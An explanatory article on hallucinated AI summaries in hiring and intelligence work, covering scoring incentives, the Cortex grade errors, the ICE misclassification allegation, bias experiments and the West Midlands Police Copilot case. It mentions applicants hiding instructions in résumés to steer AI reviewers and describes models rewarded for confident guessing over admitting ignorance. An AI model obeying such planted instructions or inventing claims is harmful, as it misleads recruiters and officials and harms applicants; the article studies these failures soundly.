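# Hallucinated outputs in AI-assisted hiring and national-security analysis

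## What the models are asked to do and how their summaries go wrong

A generative model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to write text in reply to requests. Recruiters use these models to summarise job applicants, and intelligence analysts use them to summarise material such as intercepted messages and shipping records. Both groups have more people or reports to assess than they can examine closely, so they use screening to select which ones receive further attention or action. The person making the decision may read only the summary and never open the source file, which contains the documents the model was given to summarise. Summaries sometimes add information that is not in the source file or change what it says, an error computer scientists call a hallucination.

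### From résumé to shortlist

Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best*, modelled how hiring software commonly processes résumés in order to test it for unfairness. An embedding model converts the job post and each résumé into a long list of numbers. The software ranks the résumés by how closely their numbers match the post's and keeps the top few. A generative model then writes a profile of each remaining applicant, 100 or 200 words long in their tests.

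The generative model is used only for the profile. The ranking software writes no text, so it cannot hallucinate, but it has other flaws. When Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant replaced the first name on a top-five résumé with one typical of another race or gender, the résumé fell out of the top five nearly half the time. Typing errors and missing line breaks also changed the rankings, sometimes about as much.

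A recruiter then reads the profiles, or software scores each one, and the highest-ranked applicants form the shortlist. Some employers add an automated interview, and a model condenses the transcript into another profile and score. When a score is based on the profile instead of the résumé, any mistake in the profile carries over into the score, and a recruiter can't detect it by looking at the score.

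It is hard to say how many employers work like this. The most recent figures come from a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries by Greenhouse, a hiring platform whose chief executive recommends AI voice interviews for every applicant. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of respondents already use AI to conduct interviews, with 63 per cent projected for next year. TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* reports that 79 per cent of those hiring in the UK and Ireland use AI, typically to filter applications. These figures come from a vendor and do not separate software that ranks applicants from models that write profiles.

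### From raw reporting to a decision

In *ai and expertise*, an essay on the CIA's website, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin divides intelligence work into collecting information about the world and making sense of it for officials who cannot observe it themselves. Collection yields raw reporting, such as a recruited source's account, a satellite photograph or an intercepted call. Staff translate and sort it. An analyst then summarises what seems to matter, adds a judgement, puts the result into the agency's standard report format and sends it out. An official or commander decides whether to act.

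Analysts have used software in the early stages of their work for years. Fortune (2024) reports that by 2023 the CIA was using language-processing programs for translation and to alert analysts after hours to possible developments. These alerts didn't describe the event, so the analyst had to come in and read the material. A generative model does describe the event, so the analyst can skip the reading.

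The CIA now plans to use such models much later in the analytic process. In an April speech covered in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), deputy director Michael Ellis said that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards and flag trends. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025; The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* mentions data processing and translation among them.

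Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement, and The Decoder, relaying Politico, calls it "fully autonomous", but Defense One says only that AI generated it. Defense One's weaker wording is safer, since all three accounts rely on what Ellis said.

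More than 1.3 million US defence personnel used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, though that count covers every kind of work. An analyst may also use AI twice in producing the same report. For the false ship report of spring 2026, an analyst used it first to interpret the intelligence and then to put the findings into the standard format, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which cites CNN's unnamed sources.

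### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement by a generative model that is false or that its source material does not support. Which half of the definition applies depends on the task. If an analyst asks a chatbot what a chemical is used for and supplies no documents, the answer has to be checked against the facts about the chemical. If a recruiter asks for a summary of a résumé, the summary has to be checked against the résumé. A language certificate that the applicant holds but forgot to list would be a hallucination if the model added it to the summary, even though it is true, because the recruiter would have no grounds for believing it.

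*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier research in calling a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the user's prompt and "extrinsic" if it contradicts the training data or external reality. When a model summarises a source file, the file is part of the prompt, so a summary that contradicts the file is an intrinsic hallucination. An example in the paper suggests that models can make errors even when the prompt contains the information they need. DeepSeek-V3 was asked in ten trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3, though the word has only one.

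Looking only for contradictions is too narrow a test for screening, however, because a summary can invent a certificate without contradicting a résumé that has no section on certificates. A checker therefore has to break the summary into claims, or single checkable statements, and see whether anything in the source file supports each one.

Screening decisions can also go wrong without any hallucination. Summaries can show demographic bias, treating groups differently, even when every claim in them is accurate. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant found meaningful differences by race in nearly 10 per cent of their comparisons of summaries and by gender in 1 per cent. If an applicant lies in the source file, a faithful summary will repeat the lie. In the Greenhouse survey, 55 per cent of UK and Irish employers had seen applicants claim skills they lack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe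 qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*. Applicants can also hide instructions in a résumé to steer an AI reviewer, which 25 per cent of the same employers had encountered. If a database is outdated, the model can accurately repeat a record that is no longer true.

### Six errors in two invented files

The applicant and the errors below are invented. The source file consists of a résumé for a payroll job and one line from an interview transcript.

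| Source file | Faulty summary | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "Payroll assistant, bakery chain, March 2021 to June 2023" | "Worked for a bakery chain from 2019 to 2023" | Altered fact |
| "Basic Spanish" | "Speaks Spanish" | Dropped qualifier |
| Résumé: "Member of the payroll team." Transcript: "My manager led a team of six." | "Led a payroll team of six" | Merged sources |
| (nothing about payroll software) | "Experienced with SAP payroll software" | Fabricated addition |
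| "Career break, July 2023 to January 2024" | "May lack commitment to full-time work" | Unsupported inference |
| "Ran pay for 140 staff with no late payments" | (nothing) | Omission |

Without the left-hand column, the summary seems to describe a believable payroll worker. The errors that give her longer service, better Spanish, a team and the software favour her over the other applicants, while the remark about commitment and the missing payment record count against her. Complaints from rejected applicants would therefore reveal only some of these errors.

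The same errors look like this in an invented report about a freighter:

| Source file | Faulty summary |
|---|---|
| Port agent, 5 May: "The freighter unloaded 12 crates last night, possibly pump parts. I did not see them opened." Shipping register: "The owner's other ship called at a naval port in March." | "The freighter, which called at a naval port in March, unloaded 21 crates of pump parts on the night of 4 May. The crates bore military markings. The owner is supplying the navy." |

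The military markings are a fabricated addition, a claim with no basis in the source file. The change from 12 crates to 21 is an altered fact, which anyone with the agent's message open will catch in seconds. The missing "possibly" is a dropped qualifier, a limiting word whose removal makes the claim stronger than its source. In this case, the word expressed nearly all of the agent's doubt about the cargo.

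The claim about the port call is harder to catch because it combines details from two documents, neither of which supports it. A hurried checker who searches the source file for "naval port" will find the phrase in a sentence about a different ship and may mark the claim as correct.

"The owner is supplying the navy" is an unsupported inference, a conclusion that the facts in the file do not warrant. This category is hard to define precisely, because analysts draw conclusions as part of their job and may ask a model to suggest some. The fault is presenting the conclusion as if it were reporting. In this case, the conclusion also rests on the borrowed port call and the imaginary markings.

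Last, the summary omits the agent's admission that he did not see the crates opened. An omission is a relevant fact in the source file that the summary leaves out. Strictly, it is not a hallucination, since the model has stated nothing false. It belongs with the other errors because it can mislead a reader just as badly and because checking each claim in the summary will never reveal it. To find an omission, someone has to start from the source file and check whether the relevant facts appear in the summary.

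### Why models write unsupported text

A language model generates its output piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It learns which continuations are likely during pretraining, when developers train it on an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers then adjust the model towards answers that people or automatic tests score highly. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucination to both stages.

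Their argument about pretraining is that a model would produce some errors even if its training text contained none. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are the valid ones and E the erroneous ones, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them: a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous statements. Let m be the share of statements that this test misclassifies when half of them are valid and half are errors. The share of errors in the text that the model generates then obeys

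error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

|V|/|E| is small whenever a question has many wrong answers for each right one, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the true frequencies around the cut-off, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. So if a model cannot separate true from false statements of some kind, it will also generate false ones, at a rate of roughly 2m or more.

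Models do worst on arbitrary facts, because no pattern connects them. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A stranger's employment history is arbitrary in the same way. Where the résumé has a gap, the model can fill it only with what similar applicants usually have, so it might say that a payroll assistant knows SAP when the résumé doesn't mention it.

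Post-training should eliminate hallucinations but only reduces them, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how models are scored. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A model that is 30 per cent sure of an answer, for example, gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. Of ten widely used tests that they examined in 2025, nine used this scoring.

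One proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies this to systems that answer from retrieved documents, a task closer to summarising résumés and reports. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four. A guess made with 30 per cent confidence therefore loses 2.5 points on average (0.3 − 4 × 0.7), and answering improves the expected score only when the system is more than 80 per cent sure.

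People who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so a model trained on their ratings can receive a higher reward for a plausible invention than for admitting ignorance. That might also explain why summaries drop qualifiers, although the argument concerns answers to questions, not summaries.

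The same limit applies to much of the theory. Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss factual questions, whereas the facts needed for a summary are usually on the page. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they name both a lack of knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but don't separate the two by experiment, so their analysis doesn't show how much each contributes. The scoring account is therefore a good reason to expect invented claims in summaries, but it can't be used to estimate how many a given system will produce.

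Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs, but it also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable for systems as a whole. A program that used a database to answer a fixed set of questions and a calculator to do arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Such a program would not be very useful, but its ability to leave an answer blank is worth copying. Many profile forms have a box for years of management experience, and requiring a model to fill every box encourages it to guess, as an exam does when it rewards guesses over blanks.

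## Errors about job applicants: what is documented and what is plausible

Employers seldom publish the profiles that software writes about applicants, and applicants seldom see them, so few false ones are publicly documented. Two incidents stand out. Thalamus, a software company, admits that its screening platform showed hospitals wrong grades for some medical graduates. Two unnamed officials allege that an AI tool misclassified recruits to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants, and that some started work without proper training. Unlike the payroll example, neither incident involved a model adding an extra qualification to a summary it wrote. The evidence about what generative models write or infer about applicants comes from experiments.

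### Wrong grades for trainee doctors

Medical graduates in the United States apply for residencies, the hospital jobs in which they train as specialists, through a central service run by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). From July 2025 the AAMC offered every residency programme in the service free access to Cortex, Thalamus' screening platform. The AAMC credits Cortex with halving screening time on average. *AI Transforms Otolaryngology* (Ahmed, Krane and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cortex extracts information from transcripts, personal statements and letters and arranges it in dashboards. Staff score the applicants using a scorecard that each programme designs, and Cortex doesn't rank them.

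The trouble arose in a Cortex feature that helps reviewers compare grades from different medical schools. The schools use more than 40 grading scales, and the share of students who receive "honors" in a core clerkship, a supervised period of work with patients, ranges from 5 to 99.9 per cent depending on the school. Cortex reads up to seven clerkship grades from each transcript and shows them beside a percentile.

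In autumn 2025 some of the displayed grades were wrong. Thalamus first admitted this on 6 October in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), which mentions a small number of reports from users. Ten days later, its chief executive wrote in *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) that customers had reported 10 inaccuracies in more than 4,000 inquiries. Neither post gives an example of a wrong grade or the number of applicants affected.

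Thalamus argues that the errors did little harm because the original transcripts stayed intact and one click away, nobody could filter or sort applicants by the extracted grades, and only about 10 per cent of programmes had evaluated and selected applicants with Cortex by mid-October. It also points out that in every reported case the reviewing faculty found the right grade in the official documents.

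That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because users report a wrong grade only after comparing it with something else. A reviewer who trusted the displayed grade had nothing to report, and applicants couldn't report errors because they couldn't see their own grades in Cortex. Thalamus' internal checks found more errors, and some of the grades that users reported as wrong were correct. The count of ten is therefore a poor guide to how many wrong grades reviewers saw.

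People disagree about what to call the fault. An anonymous applicant, medicalthrow, posted the story on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, under the title *GPT-5o-mini hallucinates medical residency applicant grades*. Thalamus denies any "AI hallucination" and blames optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of pages into text and had struggled with poor or badly aligned scans.

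The two explanations don't exclude each other, because Cortex uses generative models to read the transcripts. Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025), which the company updated a week before its first admission, sets out the steps:

1. If the transcript is a digital file with readable text, Cortex copies the text directly. If it is a scan, a large language model transcribes the image.
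2. Cortex discards any transcription that falls below a minimum number of characters.
3. A GPT model picks out the course names, clerkships and grades from the text.
4. Cortex displays the grade, or a "View Transcript" link if it could not determine one.

Older OCR software mainly recognises letters by their shapes. A language model also uses context, which helps it read a smudged medical term but can also lead it to fill in a likely grade where the scan shows none. If the model wrote "Pass" where the page had "Honors", the error would count as a hallucination regardless of the scan's quality, because the source file would not support the statement. Calling it a "misreading" is still more useful, because whoever has to fix the problem will then know to check the scans. The minimum length in the second step wouldn't catch such an error, because a wrong grade is about as long as a right one.

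Cortex is known to have displayed wrong grades, but the claim that a model invented any of them remains an allegation. Thalamus knows of no evidence that the errors changed who got an interview. Ahmed and colleagues' description suggests they could have, because a reviewer who glances at the dashboard can factor a wrong grade into the score by hand, even though the software never uses that grade. A programme that relied on the AAMC's public explanation would also have had little reason for extra caution, since it describes the grade extraction as OCR and doesn't mention a language model.

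To repair the feature, Thalamus ran each affected transcript through three ChatGPT models and compared the answers. It also began reading grades from the evaluation letters that medical schools write for their students. After a check against about 20,000 grades, the company announced an accuracy above 99.3 per cent. Thalamus' undated product page, *Cortex Application Screening*, claims only "more than 95 per cent" accuracy for the platform.

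Even 99.3 per cent leaves room for a good many errors. At exactly that rate, 140 of the 20,000 grades would be wrong. An applicant has up to seven grades, and if errors struck them independently, the chance of at least one wrong grade would be

1 − 0.993⁷ ≈ 4.8 per cent

or about one applicant in 21. In practice the errors probably cluster in bad scans, so that fewer applicants are affected but some of them have several wrong grades. The claim is also hard to interpret. Thalamus distinguishes precision, the share of extracted grades that are right, from recall, the share of the grades on the transcript that Cortex finds, but doesn't specify which of them the 99.3 per cent measures. For an applicant the difference matters, since a missing grade sends the reviewer to the transcript and a wrong one doesn't.

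The company also gives inconsistent dates for the feature. In its October posts, it dates the feature to 2020 and describes the season's accuracy as in line with previous years. According to its methodology, the feature launched in September 2024, which would leave one earlier season for comparison.

Checking a grade against the source file is not always enough, because the documents in the file can disagree. OPDA's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026), from an association of residency directors' groups, later reported that the transcript and school letter give different grades for about 0.6 per cent of applicants, and attributed the differences to data-entry errors in the documents. The stated margin of error is 3 percentage points, several times the estimate, so the figure is very rough. Cortex now withholds a grade when the two documents disagree, which is sensible because reading them more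 carefully would not show which one is right.

### ICE recruits on the wrong training course

The ICE case involved a different kind of mistake. The agency set out to hire 10,000 officers by the end of 2025. Recruits who had already worked in law enforcement took four weeks of online training. Everyone else took an eight-week course in Georgia that covered immigration law and firearms handling and included a fitness test. An AI tool scanned résumés to find people for the shorter training.

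According to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, two sources told NBC News that the tool grouped applicants who had no law enforcement background with former officers, and that many of these applicants went straight to field offices. Police1 attributes the mistake to keywords in the résumés, such as "officer". Raw Story reports that the tool flagged compliance officers, who check that a business follows its rules, and people who only hoped to become agents. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie's Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error* reports that the tool classified most new applicants as law enforcement officers.

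The number of recruits who missed the longer course is unknown, according to Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training*. A summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *ICE AI Hiring Error Sent Undertrained Recruits Into the Field, Report Says*, adds that the mistake was discovered in mid-autumn, that manual reviews of new hires followed, and that ICE ordered the affected recruits back to the academy. The officials did not know whether any of them had made immigration arrests in the meantime. It is unclear who first noticed the problem, or how.

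All six outlets rely on the same two unnamed officials, so their agreement doesn't corroborate the story. The allegation is specific and plausible but unproven.

If the officials are right, the tool misclassified accurate résumés, for example by labelling a "compliance officer" as a police officer. The officials' description fits a simple keyword search, which needs no generative model, and nothing in it suggests that the tool wrote any text. Calling the error a hallucination would point an investigator towards the wrong remedy. Telling a model not to invent facts won't prevent this kind of error. Showing the job title beside each label might help, because a person could then easily spot the mistake.

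The recruits and the medical graduates knew their own records best, but they were poorly placed to correct the software. The recruits had little reason to complain about a shorter course, and the graduates could not see the grades on the hospitals' screens. The applicants suing Eightfold, a hiring-software company, object to a similar lack of access, which is a separate issue from whether its assessments of them were wrong.

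### Guessing personality from a résumé

Some hiring software infers what applicants are like, beyond the facts in their applications. Cortex analyzes personal statements to assess "Academic Career Interest", according to the AAMC. Commercial products such as Humantic AI and Crystal predict personality from résumés and social media profiles. These predictions can appear in an applicant's profile next to facts copied from the résumé, and a recruiter may mistake them for facts.

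Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan (2026), in *The Unbearable Darkness Of Being (In The Job Market)*, tested whether language models can infer personality from résumés. They collected résumés from 72 students at a large US university and had the students complete a standard 30-item questionnaire measuring the "big five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry and emotional instability). For each trait, they labelled students above the group's median "high" and the rest "low". They removed names and other personal details from the résumés and asked three language models to guess the labels.

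The models guessed correctly between 44 and 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for a coin toss. The table uses counts published by Koizumi and colleagues to show how many of the 72 students each model rated "high" and how many scored high on the questionnaire. Some of the questionnaire counts differ by one from model to model, so they appear as ranges.

| Trait | High on questionnaire | gpt-oss-20B | GritLM-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
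|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 44–45 | 69 | 59 | 70 |
| Conscientiousness | 38–39 | 72 | 68 | 61 |
| Extraversion | 35–36 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Agreeableness | 35–36 | 68 | 72 | 70 |
| Neuroticism | 37–38 | 0 | 22 | 2 |

The first model, gpt-oss-20B, rated all 72 students conscientious and none neurotic, so its ratings on these traits did not distinguish one student from another. People write résumés to look organised and pleasant, and the models' ratings seem to reflect that self-presentation.

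A statistic named Cohen's kappa removes the credit that a model earns this way. It compares the observed share of matching labels, pₒ, with the share that chance would produce, pₑ, given how often the model and the questionnaire each give "high":

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On extraversion, gpt-oss-20B matched 45 of 72 labels, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.625. Chance would give 0.5, so κ is 0.25, the highest in the study. On conscientiousness, it matched 38 labels, but a model that always answers "high" would match the same 38, so κ is 0. No other combination of model and trait had a κ above 0.103.

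Koizumi and colleagues also calculated a version of kappa for agreement among the three models, which ranged from −0.100 to 0.004. They conclude that different models may interpret the same résumé in substantially different ways, but their own counts suggest otherwise for some traits. On agreeableness, the three models together gave only six "low" ratings, so they must have agreed on at least 66 of the 72 students. Kappa is near zero because almost every student received the same label, so the models would have agreed about as often by chance. An employer who bought a second model to check the first would therefore often find that the two agreed, but would learn nothing about the applicant from their agreement.

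The test was in some ways harder on the models than real recruitment would be. The prompt required a guess even when the evidence was incomplete and did not allow refusals, so the study can't show how often a model would make a personality judgement unprompted or say that it had no basis for one. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and the median split put some students with nearly identical scores in opposite groups. But the résumés came from real people, and a form with a mandatory "personality" box gives a model much the same instruction as the prompt did.

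Koizumi and colleagues then had a fourth model, a version of DeepSeek, rewrite each résumé to suit a real job advertisement from LinkedIn. Depending on the model, between 31 and 39 per cent of the extraversion ratings changed, although the students' personalities had not. GritLM reversed its neuroticism rating for more than half of the students. GritLM and Llama had rated many of the original résumés 1, 2 or 3 out of 5 for fitness for the job, and they gave almost all of the rewritten ones 4 or 5. Part of that rise may be legitimate, since rewriting a résumé can make relevant experience more prominent, but part may come from claims that DeepSeek exaggerated. Two of the researchers reviewed the rewritten résumés for format, coherence and fit with the candidate's experience, but they don't report a claim-by-claim comparison with the originals. The models also rated traits with some randomness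 switched on, which can change a rating even if the résumé stays the same.

An earlier audit, cited by Koizumi and colleagues, found a similar weakness in Humantic AI and Crystal, two products sold to employers. A change of template could alter their personality predictions even when the words stayed the same. The audit is closer to real recruitment than the student experiment because it examined the tools as sold, but it was still a test and doesn't establish that any applicant lost a job through a wrong prediction.

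### Changing the name on a résumé

A summary can also vary with details that are irrelevant to the job. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested for this by adding names typical of Black women, white women, Black men and white men to résumés that had no names. They used 100 first names for each group and gave everyone the surname Williams. GPT-4o, Command-R and Mixtral 8x7B then summarised the résumés, and the researchers compared the summaries across the four groups.

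They measured how long and how difficult each summary was to read, how positive and how subjective its wording was, and how favourably it portrayed the person. They did not check whether the summaries were true. A separate exercise with human resources staff indicated that these measures track differences that matter to people in the field. They then tested statistically whether the average score on each measure changed when the names did.

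Nearly 10 per cent of those tests showed a difference by race. Each test covers a whole set of summaries and can detect an average shift too small for a recruiter to notice in a single profile. The figure therefore doesn't mean that one applicant in ten received a worse summary, although the paper's abstract can give that impression because it refers to differences in about 10 per cent of summaries. The percentage also doesn't show which group fared better.

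Across changes of race and gender, Mixtral's summaries failed 8.59 per cent of the tests, compared with 3.91 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.74 per cent for Command-R. Mixtral's failure rate was 15.62 per cent for changes of race and 1.56 per cent for changes of gender. Command-R's low rate deserves some caution because the model is made by Cohere, where Goldfarb-Tarrant works, and the researchers had also used it to write the résumés in the main test.

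Those résumés make the setting less realistic. Command-R generated 525 of them for 21 professions, using real résumés as examples, and the real ones leaned heavily towards technology and academia. The researchers repeated the work with 1,175 less tidy résumés from a public collection and saw similar trends. In some of the synthetic résumés, they changed the name and also added awards, clubs and volunteering that suggested a particular background. A faithful summary might mention these additions, so not every difference between summaries in those cases is an error. All three models are also more than two years old, so the percentages can't be applied to the models employers use today.

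The tests show that a name or a background cue can alter the tone of a summary, but they don't measure how often the model makes false statements. An employer's model could pass every test even if it invented the same certificate for applicants in all four groups.

Names had a larger effect in the ranking stage, before any model wrote text. Changing the name pushed out more than 12 per cent of the selected résumés even when the software kept the top 100 instead of the top five. The favoured group depended on the ranking model. With one of Cohere's models, white women were the largest group among the top tenth of résumés for 37 of 77 job advertisements, and Black men for 3. With Mistral's model, white men were the largest group for 56 advertisements and white women for 4. A hiring platform that switched from one model to the other could therefore change which applicants a recruiter reads about.

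## False statements in police and military intelligence reports

West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, had to explain publicly how a false statement got into a report about football supporters, and its first explanations were also wrong. Few employers have had to do the same for an applicant's profile. Two official inquiries have published findings on the police case. In a second case, CNN reported that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. CNN did not name its sources, and no official inquiry has published findings on the incident.

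### A match that never took place

Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, was due to play the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council issues the stadium's safety certificate and takes advice from a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which includes the police and other bodies. On 16 October the SAG decided that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets. The police had recommended this, largely because of disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax in November 2024.

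The prime minister called the ban the wrong decision. Amid the criticism, the SAG's chair asked the police to put their intelligence in writing for another meeting on 24 October, where the group would reconsider the ban. The "silver" commander, who was responsible for the operation's tactics, wrote the report, which stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against the London club West Ham United.

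That match never took place. The home secretary had asked the police inspectorate to examine the intelligence. The inspectorate's head, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that one interviewee from the force traced the match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Checking the answer against a list of Maccabi's past matches would have taken a minute or two.

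Officers trying to predict how Maccabi's supporters would behave in Birmingham had good reason to ask how they had behaved in London, even though the sentence about that match mentions no trouble and so seems harmless. A call to the police in London would have exposed the error. The force apparently made few such enquiries. Cooke notes that it spoke to the Dutch police but, it seems, not to police in other places where Maccabi had played more recently.

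### How the report got past the force's checks

West Midlands Police has a dedicated intelligence structure that should have validated the material in the report, but some of the material never went through it. The "bronze" commander, who ran intelligence for the operation, had no role in preparing the report. Cooke concludes that the force therefore relied on material it had not properly validated.

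The Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises policing, describes evidence in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that nobody had authorised the use of Copilot. The failure to check its output did more damage than the lack of authorisation, because the SAG would have received the same false sentence if an officer had found the imaginary match on a supporter's website and not checked it.

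The people who received the report didn't catch the errors in time. The chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but the Home Affairs Committee found that the SAG did too little to challenge what it was told, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who holds the force to account, had asked the chief constable to explain inconsistencies in the evidence. On 1 December, Foster told the MPs that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, although his own inquiries were continuing. In the same session, he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the police account.

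One important source was a video call on 1 October, in which an officer from the force discussed the Amsterdam match with Dutch commanders. Nobody recorded the call. The officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. The email survives, but it is a summary, and the people on the call remember it differently. Cooke therefore could not establish exactly what the Dutch officers had said.

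### Eight inaccuracies, and how many came from Copilot

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October. The table condenses them.

| Statement in the police report | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place |
| 5,000 officers policed the Amsterdam disorder | Dutch commanders gave the figure as 1,200 |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force ran several sources together and presented the result as fact |
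| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, but not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police described one flag pulled down; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions a single reported assault on one driver; other taxis suffered damage |
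| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

Cooke attributes only the first of these to Copilot. Several of the others resemble errors that models make in summaries, but people can also make them without AI. One example is the figure of 5,000 officers. The force's own records of the Dutch briefing put the number at about 2,000. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had also mentioned 5,000 officers, but for an Israeli national team match in Paris. Someone may have applied the Paris figure to Amsterdam, much as one ship's port call was attributed to another in the invented summary in the freighter example. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, instead described the number as a "professional assumption".

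The Home Affairs Committee goes further than Cooke. It saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and it calls the report's false claims about the fans' behaviour "partly AI-generated". It doesn't specify which claims came from Copilot. But it cites an exchange about the 500–600 fans, the links to the Israeli military and the people in the river as an example of senior officers repeating Copilot's material, which suggests Copilot supplied at least one of those claims.

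Copilot produced one of the eight errors and possibly several more. The rest may have come from officers who misheard, exaggerated or guessed. Who or what made each error matters less for prevention than for blame, because the force could have caught some of them either way. It had already assessed official Dutch reports that gave the correct account of the canal and the injured officer. Anyone who compared the draft with those reports, claim by claim, would have found the mistakes.

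The seven errors about Amsterdam all make the disorder look worse or the Maccabi supporters look more dangerous. Cooke attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. Copilot may have contributed to the slant, since a leading question can produce a leading answer, but the same slant appears in decisions that needed no AI. Police had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Yet according to the Home Affairs Committee, police gave the SAG much more evidence about the danger from Maccabi's supporters than about the danger to them.

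Police also told the SAG that Jewish community groups in Birmingham had raised concerns about the match. In fact, the police had consulted a national charity, the Community Security Trust, whose representative had warned them that he did not speak for local Jews. Nobody has attributed that error to AI. Neither inquiry found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the recommendation.

### Whether Copilot's errors caused the ban

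The imaginary West Ham match can't have caused the SAG's original decision, because the report containing it was written a week later. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) nevertheless says the 24 October report "underpinned" the ban. That can be true only of the second decision, when the SAG reconsidered the ban and kept it in place.

On 10 October, before the first decision, the "gold" commander, who set the operation's strategy, wrote to the SAG's chair about Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of the questionable information in the letter came from an AI search. According to the committee, the letter described the disorder as "well organised" and aimed at Muslims, and claimed that people had ended up in the river. Two weeks later, the written report explicitly blamed the Maccabi fans for throwing people into the water.

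The letter also put the number of Dutch officers at 2,000. This figure matches the force's record of what the Dutch commanders told it, so it probably came from the video call rather than Copilot. When the same paragraph can contain both a number that a person misheard and a sentence that a model made up, the two kinds of error are hard to separate afterwards because nothing in the text shows where each came from.

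Police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the SAG orally on 16 October. But Cooke points out that the commanders would have had those inaccuracies in mind when deciding what to recommend. The chair had also received the letter. Copilot's material was therefore circulating before the ban and may have influenced it.

Copilot's output probably didn't create the case for a ban. The force initially planned to accommodate the visiting supporters and changed its position after the call with the Dutch police and a review of official Dutch reports. On 8 October the gold commander recommended that the SAG review their attendance. A day later the chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for the force's preference, which others had challenged. The letter of 10 October answered that request with reasons for a view the force already held. Copilot could have helped to form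 that view only if someone had consulted it earlier, and neither inquiry gives a date for the query.

Both inquiries also accept that the match was high-risk and that protests were likely whether or not Maccabi's supporters came. The SAG would quite possibly have banned them even on accurate evidence. The false statements made the decision look better founded than it was and made it harder for anyone on the SAG to argue for a less drastic measure.

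### Two denials and a correction

On 1 December Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On 6 January 2026 he appeared again, said that the force did not use AI, and attributed the match to a Google search. He had also told Cooke's inspectors that the force used no AI to prepare the report. On 12 January he wrote to the committee, admitted that the match came from Copilot, and apologised.

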